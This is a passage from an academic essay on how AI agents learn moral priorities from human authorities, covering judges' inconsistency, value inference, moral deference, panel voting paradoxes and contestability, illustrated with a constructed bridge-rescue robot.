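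The larger of their two studies analysed 52 participants. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time. The other three were controversial. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The two also differed in body weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose patient A about 53% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on average. Some never did, while others split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

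Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and found that people wavered more when the two patients had similar total scores. Haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. On the pair described above, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that the gap is so small, but the comparison is uneven because each single-session model learned from at most 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant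 who applied a fixed ranking, models of different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions may come from the modelling.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, repeated the exercise with more people. It analysed 404 participants who completed at least three of up to five sessions. Each patient was now described by eight facts, including past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar earlier result by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

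The participants in the kidney studies were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so transplant doctors might be more consistent. But a robot's authority could easily be as inconsistent as these participants, which would be a serious problem for a design that treats every correction as final. Suppose the authority puts rescue first on 86% of days and waiting first on the others, and the robot has already learned that rescue comes first. Each time the robot meets the hard case, there is a 14% chance that the authority objects. Over ten encounters, there is a 78% chance of at least one objection, which would leave the robot with each rule ranked above the other even though the authority's usual view never changed.

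### A change of mind or noise

Some changes are improvements, and a good agent should follow them. Keswani and colleagues tried to identify the kinds of change they were seeing by grouping participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 people who were stable in both respects came to rely more and more on the fact they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, since looking at one fact takes less effort than looking at eight, or they may have learned what they cared about by making many decisions. The agent should prefer their early answers if they were tired and their late ones if they were learning, but it can't tell which from the choices alone.

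Another 153 people were unstable in both respects, and their fitted weights kept shifting. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the number of sessions and the total shift. However, their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can never go down. Random answers would also make the fitted weights change, even if the person's real weights stayed the same.

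The predictions for this group got worse over time, which is better evidence of real change. A model trained on one session made more errors as more questions passed since its training, and the trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Steady noise would make the predictions equally bad throughout, but growing carelessness could produce the same pattern as a change of view. Overall, a model trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher in this group than in the steadiest group.

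### Telling values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that data on behaviour alone can't show which changes are errors, however much of it there is. They describe a person with two hidden components. The *reward function* represents what the person values. The *planner* turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

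Their first result is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person values. Since the observer can't exclude this planner, the behaviour rules out no values, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

The usual response to such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't work here either. Three simple explanations fit any behaviour:

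- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person values the opposite of what they do, and gets it wrong every time.

Each of these takes little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer. Reversing both the values and the planner in any realistic account also gives another account that is about as simple. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

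The bridge robot can face such a mirror image. Suppose, again in a constructed example, that the authority gives ten verdicts on the hard case, nine for the rescue and one for waiting. If they favour rescue and express their real view nine times out of ten, the probability of this sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%. If they favour waiting and express their real view only one time in ten, the probability is the same. Further verdicts won't help, because the two hypotheses always fit equally well. The probability-based robot from earlier avoided this problem only because someone had specified that verdicts are right nine times out of ten. Armstrong and Mindermann call such inputs normative assumptions, and they argue that every method of inferring values needs them.

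A judge who is wrong nine times out of ten is implausible, and an agent that only has to predict verdicts can ignore the issue, since both hypotheses lead to the same predictions. The issue matters in practice when the agent has to decide which verdicts to disregard. The participants who came to rely on a single fact are a realistic example, because they could have made the same choices whether they were tired or had made up their minds.

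Stated reasons make some explanations much less plausible. If the authority keeps saying "because a person is drowning", it would be odd if they put waiting first. But giving a reason is also behaviour, and whatever the authority's values are, some planner could produce the same words from them. Reasons therefore help only if the agent assumes that people usually mean what they say and know why they judged as they did. This assumption can fail, since a tired participant might sincerely but mistakenly say that only years of life matter. Still, it is reasonable, and weaker than assuming that every verdict is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as an error. A designer could build a few of these into the agent, for instance that a verdict at the end of a long shift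 counts for less.

### What to do with an unsteady authority

The simplest remedy is to ask again. If someone's answers match their settled view 86% of the time, and their lapses are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 95% of the time and the majority of five about 98%. It takes fewer questions to ask twice and accept the answer only if it is the same both times. The two answers agree in 76% of cases, and are then right 97% of the time. The remaining cases show where the person has no firm view.

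Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions when a lot depends on the answers. They think one survey is enough where 80 to 90% stability is acceptable. Repetition can't reveal a bias that is the same every time, and they point out that someone who keeps changing their answer may simply be indifferent between two patients.

An agent can also allow for errors in the judgements. Both kidney studies used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing patient A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's total score minus B's. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when *d* is 2 and 98% when *d* is 4. The agent therefore expects people to be inconsistent on close decisions, and an unexpected judgement there changes its estimates only a little. An unexpected judgement on an easy case is more surprising, and may mean that the description lacks a fact.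 This model is more realistic than the noise experiment of Alcaraz and colleagues, which corrupted easy and hard cases equally.

Close decisions also reveal the most about a person's weights, so an agent that picks its questions to learn as much as possible will ask about the cases where people are least reliable. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether picking questions this way is still worthwhile. They simulated people who answered up to 50 questions, and compared two methods of choosing informative questions with choosing questions at random.

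When the simulated people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on close decisions, the better of the two methods still beat random questions. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, choosing the questions brought little or no benefit. Some simulated people also switched to entirely new weights partway through. With five facts per case, the better method overtook random questions within 20 questions of the switch. With ten facts, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on answers that no longer applied. Looking for the most revealing cases therefore makes sense if the authority is fairly steady, but otherwise random questions are about as good and much simpler.

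If the authority has really changed their mind, the agent can give more weight to recent verdicts. Suppose each verdict counts 80% as much as the next one, and the authority says "wait" five times and then "rescue" twice. The old verdicts still outweigh the new ones, by about 2.2 to 1.8. A third "rescue" reverses this, by about 2.4 to 1.7. That is a sensible speed for a real change of mind, but three "rescue" verdicts given because the authority was tired would have the same effect. Keswani and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that reweighting suits real changes and methods that tolerate noise suit random ones, so a designer has to know which kind of change to expect.

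Asking for reasons is the most promising remedy because it can help the agent choose among the others. Suppose the authority said "rescue" last week and says "wait" today. If they explain that they have since learned how weak the current is, the agent should add that fact to its description of the case. If they say they were wrong last week, it should give today's verdict more weight. If they say it is a close call, it can treat both actions as permitted. If they say they misread the screen today, it can drop today's verdict.

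The reason given in an ordinary correction won't explain why the authority's verdict changed between two occasions. "Because a person is drowning" and "because someone is on the bridge", for example, were both true both times. The agent has to show the authority the two verdicts together and ask why they differ, much as GenEth does when two cases contradict each other. People may then invent a difference to avoid looking inconsistent. To check for this, the agent could present the same case again a few weeks later, without showing the old verdicts.

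## Who may serve as the authority, and how several judges are combined

Adding more judges can compensate for an inconsistent one, since several people seldom make the same lapse at the same time. A panel can also include people who disagree with each other. But somebody has to choose its members, and the agent still needs one verdict per case.

### The candidates

The user of a personal device has a claim to be its authority because the device acts on their behalf. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) gives the example of someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong and wants their phone to block such images. Combining many users' views to decide what the phone should show would violate that person's autonomy. The claim is weaker when the device affects other people. For example, the owner of the bridge robot may not mind if it pushes strangers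 into the water.

An overseer, such as the doctor on a ward, knows the circumstances and is responsible for what happens there. Baum and Slavkovik think that such a role can justify letting one person block a decision, even in a system that otherwise combines many views. Ethicists, who supplied the verdicts for GenEth, offer expertise. The people whom the agent affects have the most at stake and know things about their own lives that an expert doesn't. The public as a whole offers democratic legitimacy. *Democratic AI is Possible* names Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps towards involving the public.

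A written code gives everyone the same answer, and people can read it in advance. But one of the other candidates has to interpret it in each case, for example to decide whether a patient's remark amounts to a "foreseeable risk".

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, divide such proposals into "epistocratic" approaches, which defer to moral theories or experts, and democratic ones, which let the people affected decide. Either approach can use many judges or few. Jiang and colleagues preferred crowdworkers' judgements for Delphi because they thought scientists shouldn't impose their own values. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that crowdsourcing is a technique for getting moral views into a machine, and doesn't settle whose views those should be. A developer who collected a million verdicts from ethicists would still be taking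 an epistocratic approach, while one who asked the public to write a one-page code would be taking a democratic one.

### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher David Archard argued in 2011 that moral philosophers are not moral experts and should not be. Philosophers build their theories from common-sense morality and test them against it, so they reject a theory if it permits torturing people for fun. Ordinary people understand common-sense morality too, so philosophers can't claim to know more about right and wrong than ordinary people do, even if philosophers argue better.

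John-Stewart Gordon replied in 2014 that moral philosophers are experts after all. One reason to think so is that people with the same basic abilities can develop different levels of skill. Most adults can add, but an accountant is more likely to find the mistake in a company's books. Likewise, someone who has spent years studying conflicts between autonomy and harm should be better at noticing that two verdicts contradict each other, or that a case depends on a fact nobody has mentioned. Common sense also tends to fail in hard cases, where the agent most needs guidance.

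But skill in argument doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an ethicist called Sam who has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and the other attacking it. Sam can explain either side's verdict on almost any issue but has no idea which is right. A second ethicist, Alastair, has firm intuitions and wins every argument, but has made a subtle error and is wrong.

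It is also hard to tell whether a supposed expert is any good. To check an expert's record, the designer has to recognize the right answers, and a designer who can do that may not need the expert. Howell thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because we can test somebody on questions we are sure about and then trust them on others, and because we often accept scientists' expertise on other people's word. But when a designer is choosing an authority for an agent, the questions the designer is sure about are the easy ones, which nearly every candidate will get right. I would be more impressed by an expert who could explain a hard verdict to people who disagree with it.

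### Taking somebody's word on moral questions

There may be something wrong with deferring even to a reliable expert. Howell's title refers to an imaginary app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Few people mind relying on a phone to find a restaurant, but many, including Howell, feel uneasy about someone who looks up whether to eat meat.

The unease about deferring depends on what the person is asking. Deferring to a scientist about whether an animal can suffer seems fine. Asking a priest how to apply values one already holds is slightly troubling, and adopting a new basic value because the priest says so is the most troubling. Howell argues that the unease arises because a belief taken from someone else is disconnected from the person's character. A generous person gives because they are disposed to act and feel generously, while someone who looked up the answer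 shows only that they want to get it right. Howell doesn't conclude that people should stop deferring, since those who refuse may do something wrong that they could have avoided.

*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch, 2014) starts from the premise that, other things being equal, we have a moral duty to minimize our risk of acting wrongly. Suppose someone judges a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time and knows an adviser who is right 90% of the time. Ignoring the adviser makes them four times as likely to act wrongly. Enoch argues that deferring in such a case can be admirable and even morally required.

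A robot that learns from an authority has no moral view of its own. Howell allows that young children and sociopaths should defer, and the robot's position is closer to theirs than to a normal adult's. The objection that deference bypasses character mostly doesn't apply, because nothing in these designs gives the robot a character. Enoch's argument applies well to the robot, but only if the authority is more reliable than the alternatives. The robot can't check this, so the responsibility falls on whoever appoints the authority.

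Another objection to deference partly applies here. Alison Hills argues that someone who defers may know that an act is wrong without understanding why. On her account, understanding includes being able to explain the judgement and to reach the right one in similar cases. A therapy assistant that has learned the rule "report foreseeable harm" can do a mechanical version of both by citing the rule and applying it to the next patient, but an assistant that has only stored a verdict on one conversation cannot do either.

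Howell's worry applies in full to people who start asking the robot what is right, because they would be deferring indirectly to an authority they have probably never heard of. The worry is milder if the robot learned from those people's own earlier verdicts, since it would then be applying values they already hold.

### The case for letting affected people decide

Steingrüber and Baum distinguish two kinds of argument for democratic approaches. In one kind, defenders argue that these approaches will produce better results, because people usually know what is good for them and experts may have biases that put some groups at a disadvantage. Steingrüber and Baum reply that defenders still have to show that people would be better off, since voters sometimes seem to act against their own interests.

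Large groups may also be better at finding the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Members who had the same training or read the same newspapers don't judge independently, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also covers experts who vote among themselves, so it isn't a reason to prefer the public to experts. Applying it to moral questions assumes that they have correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made a vote attractive.

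The other kind of argument concerns legitimacy. If nobody can prove which norms are correct, the people who set an agent's norms need another justification for imposing them, and giving everyone affected a say might provide a political one. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument appeals to coercion. Their example is a personal assistant that refuses to buy meat. Whether the people who set its norms are coercing the user depends on the user's alternatives. A vegan supermarket coerces nobody as long as there are other shops, but if the assistant became the only practical way to shop, its refusal could amount to coercion.

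Experts could therefore avoid the charge of coercion by making sure people can choose between agents with different norms. This works for users but not for bystanders. The person on the bridge can't choose a robot that waits for them to cross, so I think there is a stronger case for consulting them than for consulting the owner.

Democratic approaches also need rules, such as one vote each, which some of the people affected may reasonably reject. A vote can't settle this without assuming a way of voting. And if people disagree deeply, the norms they can all accept may be too few or too general to guide the agent. Somebody then has to add more norms, which again risks coercion.

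Another difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Seth Baum (not the Kevin Baum of the bridge paper) points out in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that proposals for AI to follow society's combined views have to define society, and that the definition can change the result. His *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) adds that somebody could manipulate those views to change the AI's values. If an agent keeps learning from public opinion, lobbyists have a new reason to influence that opinion.

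Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone and suggest combining them, at least for some uses. For example, the people affected could say which reasons matter, and experts could add reasons they had missed or veto some. This suits learning from cases quite well. Patients could say that being able to go home matters to them, and ethicists could check whether the resulting verdicts are consistent with each other.

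### A panel that accepts the reasons but not the conclusion

Suppose a hospital appoints Ana, Boris and Chloe to oversee a therapy assistant. A patient wrote to the assistant that they "won't be around much longer" and asked it to tell nobody, and it kept quiet. The panel agrees that the assistant was required to alert a crisis service if and only if harm was foreseeable and foreseeable harm outweighs the patient's wish for secrecy.

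| Member | Was harm foreseeable? | Does it outweigh the wish? | Did the assistant have to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority isn't, because it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the members vote only on what the assistant had to do, they find no violation and the assistant learns nothing. If they vote on the reasons, the assistant learns that foreseeable harm outweighs a patient's wish, and it will report the next patient. This problem can't arise with a single judge who has a settled view.

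Changing the majority rule doesn't help. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no way of combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of individually consistent views.
- It treats all members equally.
- The panel's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
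- The panel answers every question, and its answers are consistent.

The proof for the hospital panel starts from equal treatment and a uniform rule, which together mean that only the number of votes can matter. Two members accept that harm was foreseeable, and one accepts that it wasn't. The panel has to accept exactly one of these statements, so its rule must follow either the majority or the minority in every two-to-one split. The panel's judgements are inconsistent either way, because following the majority means accepting both premises and rejecting the conclusion, while following the minority means rejecting both premises and accepting the conclusion.

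A panel can escape only by giving up one of the conditions.

| Condition given up | What the panel can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of views | Choose members with compatible views, or have them talk until their views fit together | Some disagreements never reach the panel, and talking may not resolve the rest |
| Equal members | Let one member decide | The others become advisers, and nobody can correct that member's mistakes |
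| The same rule for every question | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote only on the conclusion | The first can demand an action that most members oppose, and the second gives the agent no agreed reason |
| An answer to every question | Decide only when everyone agrees | The agent often gets no answer |

The first escape works even if the members' views differ, as long as they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Ana, Boris and Chloe can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

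Whether a panel votes on the premises or on the conclusion also affects which mistakes it makes. Suppose each member independently gets each premise right 70% of the time. When the assistant did have to report, a panel that votes on the premises says so about 61% of the time, and one that votes on the conclusion slightly less than half the time. When only one premise is true, so that no report was required, the panel voting on premises wrongly demands one about 17% of the time, and the panel voting on the conclusion about 11%. Where a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, I would have the panel vote on the premises. Votes on the premises are also more useful for an agent that learns rules, because they show it what to change.

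### Three rankings that form a circle

A panel's disagreement can also make a priority order impossible. Suppose the bridge robot is carrying urgent medicine, and the same three people rank three reasons for action: to rescue a drowning person, to avoid pushing someone off the bridge, and to deliver the medicine on time.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rescue | Avoid pushing | Medicine |
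| Boris | Avoid pushing | Medicine | Rescue |
| Chloe | Medicine | Rescue | Avoid pushing |

Ana and Chloe put rescue above avoiding a push. Ana and Boris put avoiding a push above the medicine. Boris and Chloe put the medicine above rescue. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and the three majorities form a cycle.

A robot that learns from corrections about two reasons at a time would receive all three comparisons, and no single ranking fits all of them. Asking again helps when one judge's answers vary, but here it would produce the same cycle. If all three reasons apply at once, two of the three members will rank some other reason above whichever one the robot follows.

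The panel could compare two reasons first and then compare the winner with the third, but then whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the robot's top priority, even without voting. The medicine wins if the panel starts with rescue and avoiding a push, but rescue wins if it starts with avoiding a push and the medicine.

With three judges and three reasons, only 12 of the 216 possible sets of rankings produce a circle, or about 6%. But ten reasons contain 120 groups of three, so three judges who ranked them at random would produce between six and seven circles on average. Real judges agree with each other more than random rankings do, so they should produce fewer.

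Baum and Slavkovik connect such problems to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective one while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the group ranks one option above another if everyone does, that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no one person always gets their way. A points system violates the second condition. With two points for a first place and one for a second, each of the robot's three reasons gets three points, so the robot would have to treat them as tied.

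*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) offers a more optimistic result, describing a setting in which many well-known voting rules avoid the impossibility results. A designer could then cite the properties of the chosen rule to justify the agent's decisions. However, the positive results hold only in that setting, so the designer would have to show that the panel's judgements fit it.

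Averaging weights avoids circular rankings, because numbers can always be ranked. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They estimated how much weight each person gave to different considerations and averaged the results. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines whether such averaging is fair to a minority and whether people can exploit it.

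For example, suppose two members give rescue a weight of 3 and avoiding a push a weight of 2, and the third member does the reverse. The averages are 2.67 and 2.33, so the third member is overruled whenever these two reasons alone conflict. That member could claim a weight of 5 for avoiding a push, which would raise its average to 3, above rescue's 2.67. The others might respond by claiming 5 for rescue and 0 for avoiding a push. Rescue would then outweigh avoiding a push again, but the average weight for avoiding a push would fall to 1.67, which is lower than any member's true weight. The robot would then be too ready to push people when the competing reason is minor.

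### Combining people and combining reasons

Baum and Slavkovik argue that a vote can't spare developers from deciding how different moral reasons combine. Even one judge has to combine reasons, and different ways of doing so give different verdicts on the same facts. Their example is a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child and is an important record of war.

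In one version, removing the picture has one point in its favour, the protection of children, and one against it, the loss of a historical document. Keeping it has two in its favour, its historical importance and its place in the public domain, and one against it. If an option needs at least two favourable points, only keeping the picture is permissible. If a single unfavourable point is enough to rule an option out, neither option is permissible. The choice between such rules remains even if developers ask a thousand people instead of one, because each person will combine the reasons in some way, and the developers then have to combine the people's judgements as well.

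Some decisions shouldn't be put to a vote. Baum and Slavkovik refer to the economist Amartya Sen's condition that certain matters are for particular individuals to decide, such as the pictures on one's own phone. Sen also proved that no method can always respect such rights and meet some other reasonable conditions. Still, an agent could use a panel's priorities for conflicts between people and the user's own for matters that affect only the user. Somebody would have to decide which matters those are, and the therapy patient who asks the assistant to tell nobody is a borderline case.

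### Challenging the agent and its authority

However well a panel votes, someone who wasn't on it may have good grounds to object. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, sets out a framework that lets a third party challenge an agent that claims to make moral decisions. Developers can also use it to look for problems themselves. It offers five grounds:

- **Ethical:** the agent caused harm, or violated a duty, a right or an ethical principle.
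- **Epistemological:** it had false or missing facts, or learned from biased or outdated data.
- **Explainable:** it can't give an adequate explanation of its decision.
- **Empirical:** it had the right information, but the result was not what anyone intended.
- **Evaluative:** people can't give it feedback, intervene or override it.

One of Aijaz's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and hurts it. The owner could object to the harm, the mistaken identification and the lack of an explanation. The framework also covers how far the effects reach, from one person to their family and friends, society and the whole world. The person making the complaint scores the seriousness of each effect, so the scores are useful for setting out a complaint but not for deciding it.

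None of the five grounds directly covers the choice of authority. The closest is the complaint that an agent learned from unrepresentative data. When an agent learns from a panel, people should also be able to challenge who sat on the panel and how their votes were combined. If the therapy assistant did report the patient, the patient could object in several ways, each requiring different information.

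| Objection | Information the patient needs |
|---|---|
| "I was quoting a song." | The facts the assistant recorded about the message |
| "My wish should have come first." | The priority it applied and the verdicts behind it |
| "It told my employer instead of a crisis service." | A record of what it was permitted to do and what it did |
| "Most of the panel didn't think it had to report." | The members' separate votes and the rule for combining them |
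| "Nobody on the panel has ever been a patient." | Who the members are and who chose them |

A design with readable rules can supply the first three fairly easily, but a neural network trained on verdicts has no readable priority. The last two depend on the panel's records, whatever the design. The hospital could publish votes without names, since naming members could put them under pressure.

In the design of Jahn and colleagues, people can inspect and dispute the agent's rules, and a later version might let the agent's own decision-making component dispute them too. But the Moral Advisor always has the final say, so a patient who objects to the advisor's verdict has to persuade the advisor, who may not want to admit a mistake. A hospital that used such an assistant would need an independent body that could hear complaints and overrule the advisor.

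Aijaz also acknowledges that challenges usually come after an agent is in use, and that in healthcare or war there may be no time for a challenge. One person's complaint also tends to get less attention than a problem that affects a whole community, even though an agent may make millions of decisions that each affect only one person.

A successful challenge to the authority opens all its verdicts to question, not just one. The hospital might accept, for example, that its panel should have included patients. An agent that records which verdicts led to which rules can then list the rules that need review, and a new panel can go through them. If the agent is a neural network, the hospital would probably have to collect new verdicts and retrain it.

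## Whether learning from cases avoids moral assumptions

A new panel can review every rule an agent learned from the old panel, but it can't so easily undo the decisions the designer made before any panel gave a verdict. Several researchers suggest that these decisions need not include a moral theory. If so, authorities with very different moral views should all be able to teach the same kind of agent.

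### The claims to neutrality

Dargasz argues that the two usual ways of guiding an agent take sides in moral philosophy. A designer who uses moral rewards has to put a number on every change in the world, so the agent can follow a moral theory only if it can be restated as a way of scoring consequences, and philosophers dispute whether every theory can be. A designer who installs fixed rules about what is obligatory or forbidden commits the agent to deontology. According to Dargasz, guiding the agent by reasons commits it to neither view. Someone who sees a swimmer in trouble can recognize a reason to help without first choosing a theory.

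Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a normative reason. Some point to its proper place in deliberation, some to its effect on whether an act is required, and some to its connection with good ends. Others think the question has no informative answer. Dargasz takes this range of views to show that reasoning from reasons doesn't depend on any one theory being correct.

Alcaraz and colleagues base a similar claim on the structure of ethical theories. If most theories can be described as weighing reasons on a scale, a designer can build the scale and leave the choice of theory open. They qualify this claim by putting "(most)" in brackets, reporting that philosophers are not unanimous, and calling the underlying model popular but not uncontroversial.

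Jiang and colleagues based Delphi on examples instead of a small set of fundamental principles. They consider it unlikely that philosophers will soon settle whether morality consists of objective truths or expresses human needs, and they describe their approach as "bottom-up, descriptive, and example-based". One of their reasons for this approach was that AI systems, unlike people, can't follow abstract principles. That reason is much weaker now, since language models can rewrite answers to fit a list of principles.

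Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. On their reading, Rawls proposed in 1951 to find the patterns in many people's moral opinions, and in 1971 added principles of justice that work from the top down. In the process he called *reflective equilibrium*, people sometimes have to change the principles to fit common judgements, and sometimes have to give up a common judgement because it is unjust. This supports starting from examples, but it also requires checking them against principles. Jiang and colleagues accept this and present Delphi as a first step that covers only the bottom-up half.

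### Three authorities on the same bridge

A constructed exercise can test these claims. At least one person is drowning, and a robot must cross a bridge to attempt a rescue, but someone is standing in its way. If the robot waits, everyone in the water drowns. If it charges across, each person in the water has an even chance of surviving, but the robot may push the person on the bridge into the water, where they would drown. Three authorities judge the same five cases.

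- The *maximizer* wants the robot to save as many lives as possible on average.
- The *absolutist* forbids any crossing that might push someone in, whatever the benefit.
- The *pluralist* weighs several duties. A death that the robot causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent. If the robot knocked the swimmer in earlier, it owes them a rescue, and this duty counts for half a life.

| Swimmers | Risk of a push | Robot knocked the swimmer in | Maximizer | Absolutist | Pluralist |
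|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | No | Go | Wait | Go |
| 1 | 40% | No | Go | Wait | Wait |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | Go | Wait | Go |
| 1 | 90% | No | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10 | 90% | No | Go | Wait | Go |

In the second case, for example, charging saves 0.5 lives on average and loses 0.4, so the maximizer favors charging. The pluralist counts the loss double, as 0.8, and so favors waiting.

### What a ranking can learn

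Dargasz's robot has labels for whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is drowning. Both are present in all five cases, so the robot has to treat the cases alike. If it ranks not pushing first, it agrees with the absolutist every time. It can match the maximizer in at most four cases and the pluralist in at most three. When the risk rises from 1% to 90%, the maximizer and the pluralist both change their verdict, but the robot cannot. It can learn only to be an absolutist or to be someone who always charges across the bridge.

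If the designer adds a label for a risk above 50% and another for more than one swimmer, the robot can learn to rank rescuing several swimmers first, avoiding a high-risk push second, rescuing one swimmer third, and avoiding a low-risk push last. This ranking reproduces all five of the maximizer's verdicts.

However, these labels don't suit the pluralist, whose threshold is 25% for a single swimmer the robot didn't knock in. Risks of 1% and 40% both count as low, so the robot still can't charge at 1% and wait at 40%. By choosing 50% as the cut-off, the designer has let the robot learn one authority's view but not another's.

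Dargasz recognizes the problem. In one version of the simulation, a swimmer had a 30% chance of drowning at each step. The robot kept prioritizing the rescue even though the rescue failed in most runs. Dargasz compares this to the "fanaticism" that critics see in strict deontology, as when someone refuses to break a moral rule even to prevent a catastrophe. Dargasz thinks the authority should decide whether expected results matter, but the current robot can't easily take them into account.

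In a simulation with fixed timing, the robot that learned reasons rescued everyone from drowning, but each time it pushed the person on the bridge into the water on its way. A reward-trained agent also rescued everyone, but it waited for the bridge to clear first and didn't push anybody.

Dargasz regards this success as overfitting, because the reward-trained agent had learned exactly how long a swimmer could last in that simulation, which nobody would know on a real river. That is a fair objection to the training, but it doesn't show that a robot should ignore time when it knows how much is left. All three authorities would prefer waiting if everyone could survive that way, but the robot with two labels could not learn this from any of them without also waiting when there was no time.

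Dargasz also worries that a reward-trained agent might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a morally insignificant difference. But any authority who cares about risk changes their verdict at some level of risk. For a single swimmer, the maximizer's verdict changes at a 50% risk of a push. The real danger is that nobody chose the level at which the agent's behaviour changes. A robot that never changes its behaviour avoids this danger only by acting as people who don't care about risk would want.

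### What weights can learn

Alcaraz and colleagues' learner does better, provided its graph contains the right facts. Suppose the graph lists each swimmer as a separate reason to charge, the robot's earlier push as a further reason to charge, and each level of risk as a reason to wait. Weights of 0.5 for each swimmer, close to zero for the earlier push, and 0.01, 0.4 and 0.9 for the three levels of risk reproduce the maximizer's verdicts. Doubling the weights for risk and raising the weight for the earlier push to 0.5 reproduces the pluralist's verdicts.

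The absolutist's view is harder to represent. The reason against pushing can weigh at most 5, the limit for any weight. The absolutist still wants the robot to rescue people when the bridge is clear, so each swimmer must have some positive weight. At 0.4 per swimmer, ten swimmers weigh 4 and the robot waits, as the absolutist wants, but thirteen weigh 5.2 and it charges. At 0.1 per swimmer, the smallest positive weight in the synthetic data of Alcaraz and colleagues, 50 swimmers weigh 5 and charging becomes permissible. A smaller weight or a higher limit only raises the number of swimmers needed, because enough small reasons will always outweigh a finite one.

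In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim use a similar example against the Andersons' work. A company could raise its share price by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the wrong to the manager has to be scored at −10,001 or lower to prevent this. With only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should be worth more because more people stand to profit from violating it.

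The objection applies better to additive weights than to the Andersons' later system, GenEth, which doesn't add up scores on different duties. Its principle could rank actions first by how well they avoid pushing people, and compare rescues only when the actions tie, so the ban on pushing would hold however many swimmers could be saved. Trade-offs are harder to represent in GenEth, because it needs a separate clause for each step at which a bigger rescue justifies a bigger risk.

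An expert could also build a ban into the graph of Alcaraz and colleagues by making the person on the bridge an undercutter, a fact that cancels every reason to charge. The robot would then wait however many swimmers there were, and the maximizer and the pluralist couldn't teach it to charge when the risk is low. Learning couldn't remove the ban either, because a random search will almost never give the undercutter a weight of exactly zero. So the expert would have decided, before the authority judged any cases, that the robot must wait whenever someone is on the bridge.

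### What the other learners can learn

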